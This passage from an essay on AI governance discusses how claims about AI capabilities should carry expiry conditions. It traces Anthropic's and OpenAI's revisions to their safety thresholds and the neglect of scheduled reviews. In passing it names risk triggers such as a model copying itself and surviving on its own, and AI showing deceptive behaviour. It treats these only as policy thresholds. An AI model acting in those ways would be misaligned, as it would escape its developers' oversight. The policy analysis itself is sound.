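A test can also become too easy. METR's warning about time horizons above 16 hours is one example, and biology is another. In its February account of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models exist by the time such studies end.

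The condition "this difference ends when a model passes test T" doesn't work here, because the model has passed T and the difference may remain. The entry should therefore state beforehand the test's upper limit and what to conclude when systems reach it. A cautious rule is to treat the difference as unknown from then on, so that nobody may cite it as reassurance. OpenAI did something similar when it acted on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level, without first concluding that Astra had reached it. Slow studies should also start while the quick tests still give useful answers, because a year-long laboratory trial that starts after those tests fail leaves a year without evidence.

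### When someone moves the threshold

Expiry conditions tend to change as systems approach them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the changes Anthropic has made to its own thresholds. In 2023, signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that calls for more testing, because it decided that the abilities it first described didn't justify the stricter safeguards.

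Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research several times. From March 2025 the threshold had two levels, and the lower was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the February 2026 version as having a single, much higher threshold: a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic reworded that threshold in April and again in July. The July version excludes cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but the overall pace of progress stays the same because other sources of progress have slowed.

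Each of these changes may be reasonable, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the reasons given for them are lessons learned or excuses. Anthropic explains most of its changes, and writes that the idea behind the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But Williams and Freund note that, as Anthropic itself acknowledged, the older policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could have meant very costly safeguards or a pause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra had neared the Critical level.

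A sceptic who says "models can't learn after deployment" may reply, once her expiry condition has been met, that this wasn't what she meant by learning. She may be right, but someone should record a verdict on the old wording before anyone writes a new one, and the new wording should be entered as a separate difference with its own date. The original objection would then count as having ended when Cursor began updating Composer from live use, and "models can't learn from one user's correction" would be a new objection that still holds. Someone without a stake in the answer should give the verdict, since the author of an objection has a reason to protect it.

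People can also cheat in the other direction, by choosing conditions that fit what has already happened. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, imagines conditions for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as AI showing what looks like deceptive behaviour. It argues that AI has now met or nearly met them all, so companies should pause. The exercise is a useful reminder of how quickly people get used to things. But nobody wrote those conditions in 2020, so meeting them doesn't count as a successful prediction.

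### When nobody does the review

Reviews are tedious, and the people responsible for them often have reasons to delay. Goemans and colleagues point out that developers have strong incentives to avoid the most drastic responses, such as withdrawing a model from the market. Even willing reviewers run short of time. Anthropic at first required a full assessment after every three months of improvements to a model, but in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had left its teams too little time to improve their tests. That is a fair reason, but a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months roughly triples in six months.

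To guard against neglect, Anthropic's current policy makes a named member of staff responsible for carrying it out, and roughly once a year an outside party checks whether the company has followed its own procedures. The firm with the AI assistant could do the same on a small scale by putting the review in the finance director's calendar and asking the external auditor to confirm it took place. It could also tie the review to something that will happen anyway, such as renewing the assistant's licence.

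Usually nobody can be appointed to review a claim made in a paper or an online argument, so the best protection is for the claim to expire by default, like Clymer and colleagues' deployment window, which closes unless somebody makes the case for extending it. If the review date passes and nobody has checked the claim, readers should stop repeating it in the present tense. They can still write that in the first half of 2026 the best system on Continual Learning Bench achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement, because that statement is dated and will stay true without a review.
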